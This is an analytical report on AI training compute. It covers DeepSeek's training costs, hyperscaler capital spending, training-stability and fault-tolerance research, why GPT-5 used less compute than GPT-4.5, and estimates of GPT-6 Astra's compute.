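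The $5.6 million that many people took for the cost of developing R1 covers only the final training run for V3. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report said, along with salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 12–23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost about $25–45 million.

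Epoch AI thought the saving was impressive but in line with long-running algorithmic progress. A simple comparison with Llama 3 405B, released only five months earlier, suggests much faster progress. If efficiency triples each year, it should have improved by a factor of 1.6 in that time, but the comparison gives a factor of 10. The gap is partly because Meta had chosen a dense design when mixtures of experts were already available, so the comparison overstates how quickly the best methods were improving.

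Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox.

Spending on compute then rose sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of their total for all of 2024. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. These figures include buildings and equipment for other purposes, but AI developers' own use of compute has grown even faster. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026,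 roughly triple its 2025 budget.

So the forecast that cheaper training would soon reduce demand for chips was wrong. But DeepSeek's methods may not have caused the increase in spending, because companies had already planned large data centers and reasoning models were increasing the compute needed to answer users.

Some kinds of efficiency gain also encourage larger training runs more than others. Epoch AI says that distillation mostly has an "access effect": it lets more developers reach an existing level of performance. By contrast, it expects V3's main innovations to work in larger runs than anyone has yet attempted. They include a more compact way to store information about earlier tokens and a better way to spread work among the experts. Such gains give the leading developers a reason to scale up.

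### Methods that make larger runs possible

Even if demand for capability didn't respond to price, some research would still let compute grow. Patel and Han, who ran the September 2026 experiment on recipes and data, argue in their Dwarkesh Podcast write-up that recipe research may have contributed most by "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place." As models and clusters grow, the updates to a model's parameters can become so large or so small that training breaks down. The chips can run out of memory, or communication between them can become too slow.

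Patel and Han compare a modern training recipe to a container ship and an older one to a sailboat. The ship isn't necessarily faster, but it carries far more cargo and stays upright in rough seas. Similarly, changes to normalization and to a model's starting values can keep a long run stable, and FlashAttention makes long passages practical by moving less data in and out of memory.

Hardware failures matter more as clusters grow. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average, and each failure stops the whole run for 30 minutes.

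| Chips | Average running time between failures | Time lost to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 1% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 53% |

Cutting the recovery time to three minutes would reduce the larger cluster's lost time to about 10% but would hardly matter for the small cluster. The improvement also wouldn't appear as a compute-equivalent gain, because the model would still need the same number of FLOP to reach a given loss. The 3.7-fold recipe gain that Patel and Han measured on small models therefore leaves out much of what they think recipe research achieved.

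OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, supports the argument. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company couldn't have trained it with exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI had to split the training run across several. For the next tenfold increase, Tootoonchian wanted better fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when hardware fails.

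Nobody has measured how much of the growth in compute depended on such work. A direct test would be to scale up an old recipe until it fails, then measure how much further a newer one can go. Patel and Han found that their version of GPT-3's recipe was sometimes unstable on one data set, even in very small models. But lowering the learning rate or restarting the run can often fix this, so instability may make a large run more expensive without making it impossible.

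A larger model is also of little use without more training data. Patel and Han note that the internet has a limited supply of text. They didn't test whether synthetic data can make up for this limit, which they consider a crucial question for further research.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. From GPT to GPT-4, each generation had used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training.

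Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found that using much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason could match the benefit of roughly ten times as much pre-training. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same performance.

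OpenAI could have achieved a still better result by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large model, and OpenAI didn't have enough suitable training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's.

Chips were also scarce. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to run experiments and serve users.

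These explanations come from outside OpenAI, but they fit what happened to its total compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Comparing only the final runs would miss this rebound effect.

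### What happened with GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't keep delivering gains for little extra compute. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would mean at least doubling total training compute.

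The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the company's largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's Aidan Clark said these GPUs were used for pre-training, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 400,000 GPUs were planned next, according to PC Gamer.

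OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's size, the length of its training run or its training compute, but its compute can be roughly compared with GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that gives 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. If 100,000 Blackwell GPUs ran for as long as GPT-4.5's chips, at the same utilization, GPT-6 used between 2.5 and 6 times as much compute.

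If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 11-fold in the 18 months between the two models. GPT-6 may therefore have ended the dip without returning OpenAI to the earlier trend. A longer run, more chips or a switch to 8-bit arithmetic could close the gap.

### What the dip says about measuring progress by compute

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it at useful tasks such as coding and search, so progress can continue even when training compute drops from one model to the next. This doesn't mean that compute no longer helps. OpenAI changed both its methods and the amount of compute, and we can't separate the effects of the two changes by comparing only these models.

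The fivefold yearly trend also describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At fivefold growth per year, compute would have increased 56-fold over that period. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model of its time, but according to the Transformer article, it wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

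How much GPT-6 improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on a different index. In coding tests, however, GPT-6 scored two points higher with a third as many tokens. Someone who compared training compute only with the Artificial Analysis index would conclude that OpenAI's largest training run had brought no improvement.
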